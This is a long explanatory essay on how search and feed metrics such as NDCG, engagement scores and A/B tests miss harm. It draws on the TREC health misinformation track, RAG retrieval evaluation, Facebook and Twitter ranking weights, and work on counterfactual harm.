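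The TREC misinformation track took the idea of two scores further. Clarke and colleagues considered using their preference order, which runs from 12 down to −3, as the gains in NDCG. They decided against it, partly because NDCG would ignore the incorrect pages and partly because the values are not gains. The values rank kinds of pages by assessors' preference but don't measure how much assessors prefer one kind to another.

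Compatibility uses only the order of the values. The organisers sort the pages with positive values into an ideal helpful ranking and those with negative values into a harmful ranking, with the worst pages at the top. In 2021, the worst pages were the most credible incorrect ones.

To measure how closely a system's ranking resembles one of these, the software goes down both lists together. At each depth *i* it counts the pages that the top *i* of one list shares with the top *i* of the other. If that count is *oᵢ*, the similarity is

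Σ *p*^(*i*−1) × *oᵢ* / *i*,

where *p* is a number below 1 that gives less weight to greater depths. Dividing by the similarity of the ideal list to itself makes 1 the maximum.

In the three-page example, the ideal helpful list contains only the correct page and the harmful list contains only the ice page, so nobody has to assign a number to the harm the ice page does. Both orders that begin with the correct page score 1 for helpfulness. With *p* set to 0.95, the harmful score is 0.68 when the ice page is second, 0.53 when it is third, and 0 when it is absent.

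The helpful ranking also includes neutral pages, which neither support nor discourage the treatment, so a vague but reputable page about burns counts as mildly helpful.

Ranking systems by a single score also requires deciding how to trade help against harm. For 2022, Clarke and colleagues made the primary measure the helpful score minus the harmful one. In 2021, the same subtraction put the run mt5 first among the automatic runs, with a difference of 0.043. A run from the University of Geneva came second with 0.042, but its harmful score was 0.095, compared with 0.153 for mt5. Most people choosing a search engine for health questions would want to know about that difference in harmful scores.

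### What the misinformation tracks found

Scoring helpful and harmful results separately can show how an improvement in relevance affects harm. The 2021 run mt5, which used a neural language model to rerank the results of a keyword search by relevance, had higher helpful and harmful scores than the organisers' keyword search. The University of Waterloo team behind mt5 also submitted its own keyword search, called bm25 after the formula it uses. This comparison is fairer because bm25 worked from the same question as mt5, and mt5 again scored higher on both measures. Clarke and colleagues report helpful scores of 0.130 for bm25 and 0.195 for mt5, and harmful scores of 0.123 and 0.153.

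The reranking raised the helpful score by half and the harmful score by about a quarter, so on balance it was probably worth having. But it also brought up more dangerous pages, which is still uncomfortable.

In 2022 the same team submitted some runs that amount to a test of NDCG. According to NIST's *Runs*, the team first had GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, predict a yes or no answer to each question. For most runs, GPT-3 then rewrote the question as a statement that agreed with the prediction, and the rerankers looked for pages that matched the statement. For the runs with "neg" in their names, the team inverted the prediction before GPT-3 rewrote the question. GPT-3 had been right on 43 of the 50 questions, so the inverted answers were right on seven.

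For a question about icing burns, an ordinary run would search for pages that match a statement like "ice does not help a burn", and a "neg" run would search for pages that match "ice helps a burn". NIST's results give each run four scores that matter here.

| Run | Pages ranked by | NDCG, useful | NDCG, useful and correct | Compatibility, helpful | Compatibility, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
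| bm25 | Keywords | 0.639 | 0.553 | 0.193 | 0.149 |
| hm22.mdt5 | Relevance to the question | 0.746 | 0.658 | 0.278 | 0.189 |
| hm22_ref.mt5 | Match with the predicted answer | 0.749 | 0.700 | 0.328 | 0.126 |
| hm22_ref_neg.mdt5 | Match with the opposite answer | 0.731 | 0.630 | 0.239 | 0.245 |
| hm22_ref_neg.vera_mdt5 | The same, then support for the opposite answer | 0.689 | 0.564 | 0.172 | 0.299 |

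NIST gives hm22_ref_neg.mdt5 an NDCG of 0.731 for usefulness, compared with 0.639 for keyword search. Its harmful score is also much higher, at 0.245 against 0.149. Judged by NDCG for usefulness, a system built to find wrong answers looks much better than keyword search, which was not built to favor any answer. Its helpful score is also higher than that of keyword search, because pages that argue about a treatment tend to match the statement whichever side they take.

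The last run in the table has an NDCG 0.05 higher than that of keyword search, even though a reader would be worse off with it. According to NIST's figures, its helpful score is lower and its harmful score is twice as high.

The column for useful and correct pages shows how much better labels can achieve with the same formula. An incorrect page now earns nothing, so harm no longer gets credit, but it isn't penalized either because zero is still the lowest a page can earn. The scores spread out in roughly the right way, and the run that sought the predicted answer does best. But both inverted runs still score higher than keyword search. The last run's margin is only 0.011, which could easily be chance, but a metric that accounted for harm should place it far below keyword search.

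An ordinary search system in effect inverts its answers by accident whenever its predicted answer is wrong, as GPT-3's was for seven questions. Plain relevance reranking also raises harm, though by less. In NIST's results, hm22.mdt5, which reranked pages for the original question, has a harmful score of 0.189, and a simpler version without the second reranking model has a score of 0.194.

*Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model* (Pradeep and Lin, 2024) explains how the Waterloo team's best runs raised the helpful score and lowered the harmful one. Most of the improvement came from rewriting the question to fit the predicted answer. In NIST's results, this step alone lowered the harmful score to 0.126, below that of keyword search, while the usefulness NDCG hardly changed.

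The team then added a model called Vera, which reads a page and estimates the probability that it supports the treatment (*t*) or opposes it (*f*). If the predicted answer is "yes", the final score of a page is

λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × (*t* − *f*),

and if the answer is "no", *f* − *t* takes the place of *t* − *f*. The best submitted run, with its harmful score of 0.089, set λ at 0.95 and combined two ways of predicting the answer.

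The typical entry did much less for safety. By Pradeep and Lin's figures, the median helpful score across all the 2022 entries was 0.246, clearly better than keyword search, but the median harmful score was 0.147, almost the same as keyword search. Teams in this track knew that the organisers would score them on harm, so teams elsewhere probably pay less attention to it.

These results weaken one objection to measuring harm, which is that somebody must work out the right answer to every question in advance. GPT-3 was right 86% of the time. In another team's entry, a person pasted each question into Google, took 28 seconds on average to decide, and was right 84% of the time. In later tests, Pradeep and Lin reached 94% with GPT-4, matching the best human entry. But yes-or-no medical questions are easier to check than most, and evaluators who use a model's answers to label pages will reproduce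 its mistakes.

Giving a system the right answers doesn't remove all the harm. When Pradeep and Lin gave their system the organisers' answers, the harmful score fell only to 0.080. The remaining errors must come from the ranking, for instance when the system fails to detect that a page argues for the wrong answer.

### Retrieval for language models

Search results increasingly go to a language model instead of a person. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers often still test the search system with NDCG, even though the metric is based on two observations about people.

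*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) argues that NDCG's discount for lower ranks and its zero for irrelevant passages both fail when a language model reads the results. The discount suits people, who read from the top and may stop, but a model receives all the passages at once and tends to make the best use of those at the beginning and the end. The zero is also a poor fit because a model may build its answer on an irrelevant passage that a person could quickly skip.

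In one experiment, six models received questions along with five passages, only one of which contained the answer. In one condition, the other four passages were weak distractors, which rarely prompted a model to answer when it saw them alone. In the other condition, they were strong distractors, which usually prompted an answer. Both conditions had the same mix of relevant and irrelevant passages, so NDCG and the other standard metrics would score them equally. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with the strong distractors for every model. Qwen 7B, a small open model, had the largest drop, from 88% to 79%.

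This is the equal-labels argument again, with a language model in place of the person searching. A search system that is better at finding passages that look like answers also makes more convincing mistakes. Trappolini and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues, who found that the irrelevant passages fetched by strong retrieval systems mislead models more than those fetched by weak ones. This is similar to the reranking results in the misinformation track.

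Their proposed replacement, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG), brings back negative gains. For each passage, they estimate the probability that the model will attempt an answer when it sees only that passage. This is the passage's utility *u* if it contains the answer. If it doesn't, they put a minus sign in front. The score for *k* passages is

UDCG = σ( (sum of positive *u*) / *k* + γ × (sum of negative *u*) / *k* ),

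where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. That keeps the score bounded without any division by an ideal. The simple version ignores rank altogether, and a second version learns a separate weight for each position.

Suppose one passage contains the answer and has a utility of 0.95, and the four others each have −0.1. With γ at one third, which Trappolini and colleagues found to work well, the UDCG score is 0.54. If each of the four has −0.9 instead, the score correctly falls to 0.49. The drop looks small because σ compresses it, but NDCG would score both cases the same. Across five sets of questions and six models, UDCG improved the correlation with the accuracy of the final answer by up to 36% over traditional metrics.

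Trappolini and colleagues can also use accuracy to set the penalty, whereas the signed versions of NDCG offered no way to set it. They can try different values of γ and see which best predicts the model's errors. Nobody has to judge how bad a distracting passage is, because accuracy, the outcome they care about, is easy to measure.

But that outcome is the model's accuracy, not the reader's welfare. UDCG would probably catch the ice page. The model that labels passages is given the correct answer to each question, so if that answer is "no", a page recommending ice counts as a distractor and lowers the score, but only by as much as an equally distracting passage about a film's release date would. The method also assumes that a passage with the right answer contains nothing distracting, so a page that correctly warns against ice and then recommends butter would only raise the score.

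## What clicks, watch time and other engagement signals record

Nobody could pay assessors to label every post in a social media feed for every user, so the companies that run feeds rely mostly on implicit feedback, meaning actions people take without setting out to rate anything, such as clicking, sharing or watching a video. These labels are plentiful and nearly free, but they record only what a person actually did, not whether it left the person better off.

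### The weighted engagement score

A company turns these traces into a ranking in a few steps. It logs what people do with the posts they see. It trains models on the log to predict how likely a given user is to click on, like, share or comment on a given post. It then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total. For user *u* and post *i*,

score(*u*, *i*) = *w₁p₁*(*u*, *i*) + … + *wₖpₖ*(*u*, *i*),

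where each *p* is the predicted probability of one kind of action and the matching *w* is the number of points the company gives that action.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), based on a workshop with people from seven major platforms, describes a sum like this as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, though the full version often has hundreds of extra terms. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

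Suppose a feed can show either of two posts. In one, a nurse explains how to cool a scald under the tap. In the other, someone falsely claims that the local hospital turned away a scalded child. The probabilities below are illustrative, but the points come from a scale Facebook adopted in 2018.

| Action | Points | Nurse's post | Hospital rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 6% |
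| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| Total score | | 0.60 | 1.55 |

The rumour scores much higher than the nurse's post, and nearly all of its lead comes from comments. If every action earned one point, the nurse's post would score higher, by 0.23 to 0.15. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the change in order comes entirely from the weights somebody chose.

Weights can also be negative. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party guide to what appear to be Twitter's weights, lists likes and retweets at 0.5 to 1 and signs of explicit dislike or rule-breaking at −74 to −369, so one such sign cancels at least 74 likes. Search software often sets negative labels to zero. This formula allows large penalties, but it is difficult to find a signal to attach them to.

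### What an action leaves out

People rarely send negative signals. At most of the platforms in the workshop, only a few percent of users used any ranking control other than the follow button. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When users leave a setting unchanged, that may also reflect the default more than what they want. When Facebook's parent company, Meta, required users to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

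The few negative signals that users do give are useful. Facebook trained a model to predict dislike from small actions such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Using the model's predictions in ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10%.

Positive signals are plentiful but ambiguous. In 2018 a BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that many people were criticising BuzzFeed for writing it. A formula that counts comments gives a complaint as many points as a thank-you. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the site allows, even when they say afterwards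 that they don't like them.

Watch time partly corrects for misleading titles, since people tend to abandon videos that have them. In 2012 YouTube began to maximise a mix of clicks and watch time, and reported that clicks fell in the short term but more people kept coming back in the long term. But someone with a scalded arm who watches one minute of good advice and runs to the tap adds less watch time than someone who sits through twenty minutes of home remedies. Shares are also hard to interpret, because people pass things on as warnings or jokes, and often before they have tried the advice.

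The log also records only what happens inside the app, so it misses regret the next morning or a visit to a clinic. It doesn't show what the person would have done otherwise, which must be known to establish harm. Jannach and Bauer (2020) make the same point about benefit in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, noting that a shop may gain little from recommending something the customer would have bought anyway.

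Companies know about these gaps. In a Facebook announcement, *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, Yu and Tas (2015) acknowledged that likes, comments and shares don't always fully show what matters to people. Five of the seven platforms in the workshop also surveyed users about individual posts. Since few users see a survey, companies train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform estimated that predicted and actual answers typically have a weak correlation of about 0.2.

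### Offline tests and disliked items

Academic researchers usually have no live users to study, so they test recommenders on old data. They take a table of past ratings or purchases, hide some of the entries and score each algorithm on how well it predicts the hidden ones. Precision, a common score for ranked lists, is the share of recommended items that the user liked, according to the hidden entries.

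Jannach and Bauer looked at 117 papers on recommenders from two major AI conference series in 2018 and 2019 and found that over 92% used only offline tests. They compare this habit to Robert McNamara's reputed overreliance on easily gathered numbers as US defence secretary during the Vietnam War. They also cite a series of studies in which offline results poorly predicted how well an algorithm worked in practice.

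Precision ignores disliked items, which Frolov and Oseledets's discounted cumulative loss was one way of counting. Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation*, study two simpler ones:

- anti-precision = disliked items recommended / all items recommended
- fallout = disliked items recommended / all disliked items

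If a music service treats a skipped song as a disliked one, its skip rate is anti-precision.

Counting dislikes as well as likes adds information because users leave most items unrated. If they rated everything in the lists, precision and anti-precision would add up to 1. On a standard set of film ratings, Mena-Maldonado and colleagues found that users had not rated, on average, 83% of the films in the algorithms' top tens. When these films stayed in the lists, algorithms that recommended more liked films also tended to recommend more disliked ones, so the two metrics often disagreed about which algorithm was better.

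The cause is popularity. If *r* is the share of users whose rating of a film is in the training data, the measured precision from recommending that film to everyone else is proportional to

(share of raters who like it) × *r* / (1 − *r*).

Measured precision is the share of recommended items that users have rated and liked, and measured anti-precision is the share they have rated and disliked. Suppose 80% of raters like each of two films, but 40% of users have rated the first and only 5% have rated the second. The first film then looks eight times better on precision and eight times worse on anti-precision, even though raters like the two equally.

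A researcher who adds anti-precision to catch bad recommendations may therefore mainly penalise popular films. Many datasets also record only positive actions, such as purchases, so they contain no dislikes to count.

### When people use more than they want

The usual justification for engagement signals is revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when that assumption fails. It compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party, where a guest who empties the bowl may be hoping that the host won't refill it. The paper describes an imaginary company with no profit motive that wants its users to be happy but can see only how long they stay.

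In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side takes the next one with probability *p*, which they call moreishness. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. The time spent on an item would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

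A visit therefore has two phases. The user first sees an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items that the reflective side wants, and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive side then keeps going for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more items, each of which costs the user *W*. Adding these up gives

value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *v* is 3 and *W* is 1, different feeds compare as follows.

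| Feed | *p* | *q* | Items seen | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds interest longer | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 6 |
| Moreish | 0.5 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 1/2 | 5 | 1 |
| Longest visits | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 0 |

When visits go from two items to three, the company can't tell from their length whether users are getting more value or less. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, visits lengthen until *p* passes 0.8. The user then stops visiting, because their reflective side knows how visits tend to go and no longer thinks they are worth it.

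The longest visits harm the user compared with the original feed, because they remove all the value the user got from visiting it. They don't harm the user on average compared with staying away, since anyone who expected to be worse off would stay away.

Some moreishness can benefit users, since gripping items can also be more enjoyable. Suppose each item has a value of 3 + 2*p*, where *p* is how moreish the feed is. The best feed for the user then has *p* at 0.5 and is worth 5, compared with 4 for a feed with no pull. The feed with the longest visits has *p* at about 0.88 and is worth nothing to the user.

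Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to know how to treat a burn may watch all six parts of a padded series because the answer is in the last one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed in their model is worse for users than the best feed, it must either be more moreish than the best feed or hold users' interest for longer with items of lower value.

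They also prove that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If *p* never exceeds *α*, and *v* always stays within *β* of some typical value *v₀*, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2*βT* + *α*(*v₀* + *β*)/(1 − *α*),

where *T* is the length of a visit to the feed that is best for the user. If *α* is 0.05, *β* is 0.1, *v₀* is 3 and *T* is 2, the loss is at most 0.56 from a visit worth about 4. A library of science lectures might come close to meeting these conditions. A mixed feed of family news, gossip and politics probably doesn't, because its items differ so much in value. A company could investigate by asking people how long they want to spend on the app and comparing their answers with how long they stay.

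### Facebook's weights

Facebook has tried to make its engagement score reflect well-being. In January 2018 Zuckerberg said he was changing his product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content" to encouraging "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Mosseri (2018) explained in the company's announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with friends and show those posts higher. It would not count posts that goaded people into commenting as meaningful, and would continue to demote them.

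According to internal documents reported by Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. CNN, reporting on an internal note, says that "significant" meant at least five different words or word fragments, or in some cases a photo or video. An abusive comment could therefore earn as many points as a sympathetic one. CNN also reports that Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. (The two reports disagree about RSVPs to events, which earned 30 points in one and 15 in the other.)

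The change worked by the company's usual measures. Time on the site fell, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests that August. The evidence from users is mixed. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many thought their feeds had got worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people that found no effect on general well-being.

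Staff were more worried about what was spreading, and researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new weights favoured. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* cautions that early coverage of the leaks, including its own, was naive about the role of employees' internal posts. A memo may be one person's opinion, so the results of Facebook's tests deserve more weight.

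Facebook then revised the formula piece by piece. In spring 2020 it removed a boost for health and civic posts that were likely to draw comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider version but, according to an employee's notes, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. An internal Facebook document proposes extending the change to all content in countries the company considered at risk, because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them there. The proposal included checking the effect on misinformation and inflammatory content, as well as on meaningful interactions and visits. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

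*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2017 Facebook began valuing each emoji reaction at five likes. By September 2020 the values ranged from zero to two, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, and the company eventually cut the angry face to zero. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the headline about anger is misleading, because the extra points went to all five new emoji, including "love". The correction is fair, but it also shows a flaw in the score, which gave delight and fury the same positive value.

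Nieman Lab (2021) reports that after Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site didn't change. This supports the view that leaving harm out of a metric is a choice, since changing one number made the feed less misleading without reducing activity. But the activity figures alone would not have revealed the improvement, so someone had to measure misinformation separately.

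### The audit of Twitter

Milli and colleagues studied Twitter's ranking from outside the company in February 2023. They recruited 806 US adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

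The table gives the average difference between the tweets the algorithm picked and the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied among the most recent tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
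| Reader's view of his or her political opponents | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. But it was a misleading guide to which political tweets they wanted. The algorithm picked angrier ones, and people wanted these less than the ones they would have seen in date order.

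Feeling angry doesn't mean a user was harmed, and some of the anger may have been a reasonable response to the news. The audit measured feelings right after reading, so it can't show whether they lasted. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the date-ordered list, because people often follow accounts it has shown them.

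Ranking posts by what people say they want, instead of by clicks, would not guarantee a less harmful feed, because people can want things that are bad for them. When the researchers re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by their stated preferences and kept the top ten, the new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But hostility fell mainly because the new list had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

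Showing posts in date order isn't a safe default either. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2020 tests in which date order raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the companies' ranked feeds scored quality separately from engagement, so the tests are better evidence for scoring quality than for ranking by engagement.

### Do people leave a feed that is bad for them?

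Defenders of engagement metrics can accept these problems with single actions and point to retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. A Facebook employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The model from Kleinberg and colleagues partly supports this, since its users abandon a feed that becomes too moreish. Those with better things to do leave first, so longer visits combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign for the company.

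People use ranked feeds more than date-ordered ones. In the 2020 tests, feeds ordered mostly by date cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" but argued that ranking discourages people from sharing personal news. In some long-running experiments, demoting clickbait or tabloid-style videos eventually increased use. Retention therefore penalises some kinds of junk, probably the kinds that people come to recognise.

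Other evidence is less favourable. In Facebook's August 2018 tests, daily users mostly increased, although many users said that summer that their feeds had got worse. When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation, but their activity didn't change. Milli and colleagues had expected Twitter's algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test whether their rankings retain users, and people should return to a feed that makes them feel good. Readers were a little happier, but they were also angrier, sadder and more anxious. This was the only one of the study's five main hypotheses that failed.

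Retention also reacts late. In the example above, the user keeps visiting while the value of a visit falls from 4 to 1, and leaves only when it drops below zero. Real users may stay even longer because their friends are on the same network. Cunningham and colleagues note that finding the weights that maximise retention takes many large, long experiments, so even a company that cares only about retention will struggle to find them.

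People can leave an app because it harmed them only if they notice the harm and know where it came from. Someone who ices a burn because a video recommended it may never link the slow healing to the video, and may well spend more time on the app while resting the arm.

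## How averages and short tests hide the users who are harmed

Companies usually run an A/B test to decide whether to change a ranking. The test compares average outcomes fairly, but it doesn't show how many people the change made worse off, even if the company measures the right outcome.

### How many people lost

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with the old version of a feed and 65% with the new one. Each person used only one version, so the test can't show what the same person would have thought of the other. The increase could mean that 5% of users gained and nobody lost, or that more than 5% gained and some lost.

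Users fall into four groups. Some would be satisfied with both versions (a share *b*) and some with neither (*n*). Others would be satisfied only with the new version, so they gain from the change (*g*), or only with the old one, so they lose (*h*). The test measures two sums:

*p₀* = *b* + *h* (satisfied with the old version)

*p₁* = *b* + *g* (satisfied with the new version)

Subtracting gives *p₁* − *p₀* = *g* − *h*. The test therefore shows how many more people gained than lost, but not how many lost.

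It does set limits on *h*. Since *h* = *p₀* − *p₁* + *g*, and no share can be negative, *h* is at least *p₀* − *p₁* and at least zero. Everyone who lost would have been satisfied with the old version and dissatisfied with the new one, so *h* can't exceed *p₀* or 1 − *p₁*. Together,

max(0, *p₀* − *p₁*) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*p₀*, 1 − *p₁*).

When satisfaction rises from 60% to 65%, the share of users made worse off can be anything from 0 to 35%. Each row of this table would produce the same test result.

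| Case | Satisfied with both | Gained | Lost | Satisfied with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses | 60% | 5% | 0% | 35% |
| Opinions of the two versions are unrelated | 39% | 26% | 21% | 14% |
| As many as possible lose | 25% | 40% | 35% | 0% |

A larger test would measure the 60% and the 65% more precisely but leave the range just as wide. Showing each person both versions can help with some products, but the first version may have changed the person before they try the second. For example, someone who has iced a burn can't then try cool water on the same fresh burn.

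Data about users can narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calculates the bounds separately for each kind of user and then averages them. Suppose half the feed's users are long-standing and half are new.

| Users | Satisfied with old version | Satisfied with new version | Share who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing | 90% | 70% | 20–30% |
| New | 30% | 60% | 0–30% |
| All | 60% | 65% | 10–30% |

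The overall result is still 60% against 65%, but now at least a tenth of users must be worse off. Kallus proves that the data allow no tighter bounds. The upper and lower bounds are equal only if, within each kind of user, everyone would have the same outcome under at least one version.

Kallus also applied the method to an experiment with unemployed people in France. Switching from private to public job counselling slightly raised the average rate of finding work within six months. The method's estimate of the minimum share harmed by the switch was zero without personal data, but above zero with it, even after allowing for sampling error. This means some people would have stayed unemployed because of the switch, even though it helped on average. The personal data were not very informative, though, and the method can't identify which people were harmed.

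### The counterfactual harm theorem

Richens and colleagues show in *Counterfactual harm* why choosing a better objective, such as the user's health instead of clicks, may not be enough to avoid this problem.

In a hypothetical example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have recovered without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while the first harms nobody.

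Richens and colleagues prove that an action's average effect on people's welfare, compared with a default action, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Two treatments can therefore each raise survival by 30 percentage points, one through 30 points of benefit and no harm, the other through 40 points of benefit and 10 of harm. Someone who only wants to maximise survival would have no reason to prefer the harmless one.

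The theorem concerns what the paper calls factual objectives, which are scores that depend only on the circumstances, the action taken and the outcome, not on what would have happened otherwise. Clicks, survey answers and survival rates are examples. An action is "strictly harmful" if some other action would leave the user at least as well off on average and cause less expected harm. According to the theorem, for any factual objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the objective can favour a strictly harmful action, even if the developer retrains the system after the change.

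The two treatments show roughly why. A hospital could penalise deaths more heavily when they follow the second treatment, so that its system picks the first. If the treatments then swapped mechanisms, the first would kill 20% of patients and the second would merely fail for 40%. Survival would still be 80% for both, so the system would keep picking the first, even though it would now be the harmful one.

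The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- One agent takes one action, and there is a default action to compare it with.
- No hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.
- Outcomes matter enough to the user. For the default and at least two other actions, the best outcome of any one must be better than the worst outcome of any other. This would fail for a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated.

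These conditions are fairly mild, but the theorem proves only that a bad environment exists for every factual objective. It doesn't show that such environments are common or that the harm in them is large.

Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for expected harm from the user's utility, a measure of how well off the user is. They prove that maximising the result never favours a strictly harmful action. They tested the method on a model of how patients respond to different doses of the drug aripiprazole. A dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

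Penalising risk is not a substitute for penalising harm. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. It can multiply her stake, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variation in her return never makes that trade, because the trade leaves the variation unchanged while shrinking the stake reduces it. A harm-averse assistant never lowers her expected return.

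But to calculate the penalty, the developer needs a causal model that predicts what would have happened to the same person under the default. An A/B test alone can't provide such a model, as the range from 0 to 35% shows.

### Objections to counterfactual harm

Some statisticians oppose basing decisions on outcomes that no one can observe. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided" and expect it to cause harm.

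Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe an alternative called interventionist harm. Under this definition, a treatment does harm if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it, which experiments can measure. The definition also fits medical practice. A doctor meets the standard of care by prescribing a treatment that trials found to be as good as the usual one, even if a few patients would have done better on the usual one. By this definition, the change from 60% to 65% does no harm unless some recognisable kind of user does worse on average.

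Giving extra weight to harm can also lead to more bad outcomes. Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrate this in *Russian roulette* (2024) with a choice between a one-in-six and a one-in-seven chance of dying. If the two outcomes are independent, then out of every 42 people, choosing the safer gun saves 6 who would have died with the other and kills 5 who would have lived. If each life saved counts half as much as each life lost, the 6 saved count as only 3 against the 5 killed, which favors the more dangerous gun.

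Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that giving harm extra weight can look reasonable in another setting with the same numbers. Suppose demanding cash bail prevents 14% of defendants from being rearrested but causes the rearrest of 12% who otherwise would not have been. A judge might reasonably care more about the second group. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences are coherent if they apply to the full set of possible outcomes, not just the ones that occur. This answers the charge of incoherence, but people still have to decide when harm deserves extra weight.

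A problem closer to product testing comes from Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. They invent three options for patients with latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics, 1/6 recover without side effects |

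Strong antibiotics benefit at least half of patients compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics benefit at least half compared with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A company that ships a series of changes, checking only that each helps at least as many users as it harms, could likewise end up with a product that most users find worse than the original. Comparing every version with the same fixed baseline avoids this cycle, because each version then has a single figure for harm.

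Philosophers also worry about harm that would have happened anyway. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the drone, but it clearly harmed them. A feed that recommends icing a burn might escape blame because the user would have found the same advice in another app a minute later. Beckers and colleagues handle such cases with a more elaborate account of causation. They also quote the philosopher Bradley, who calls the concept of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with other concepts.

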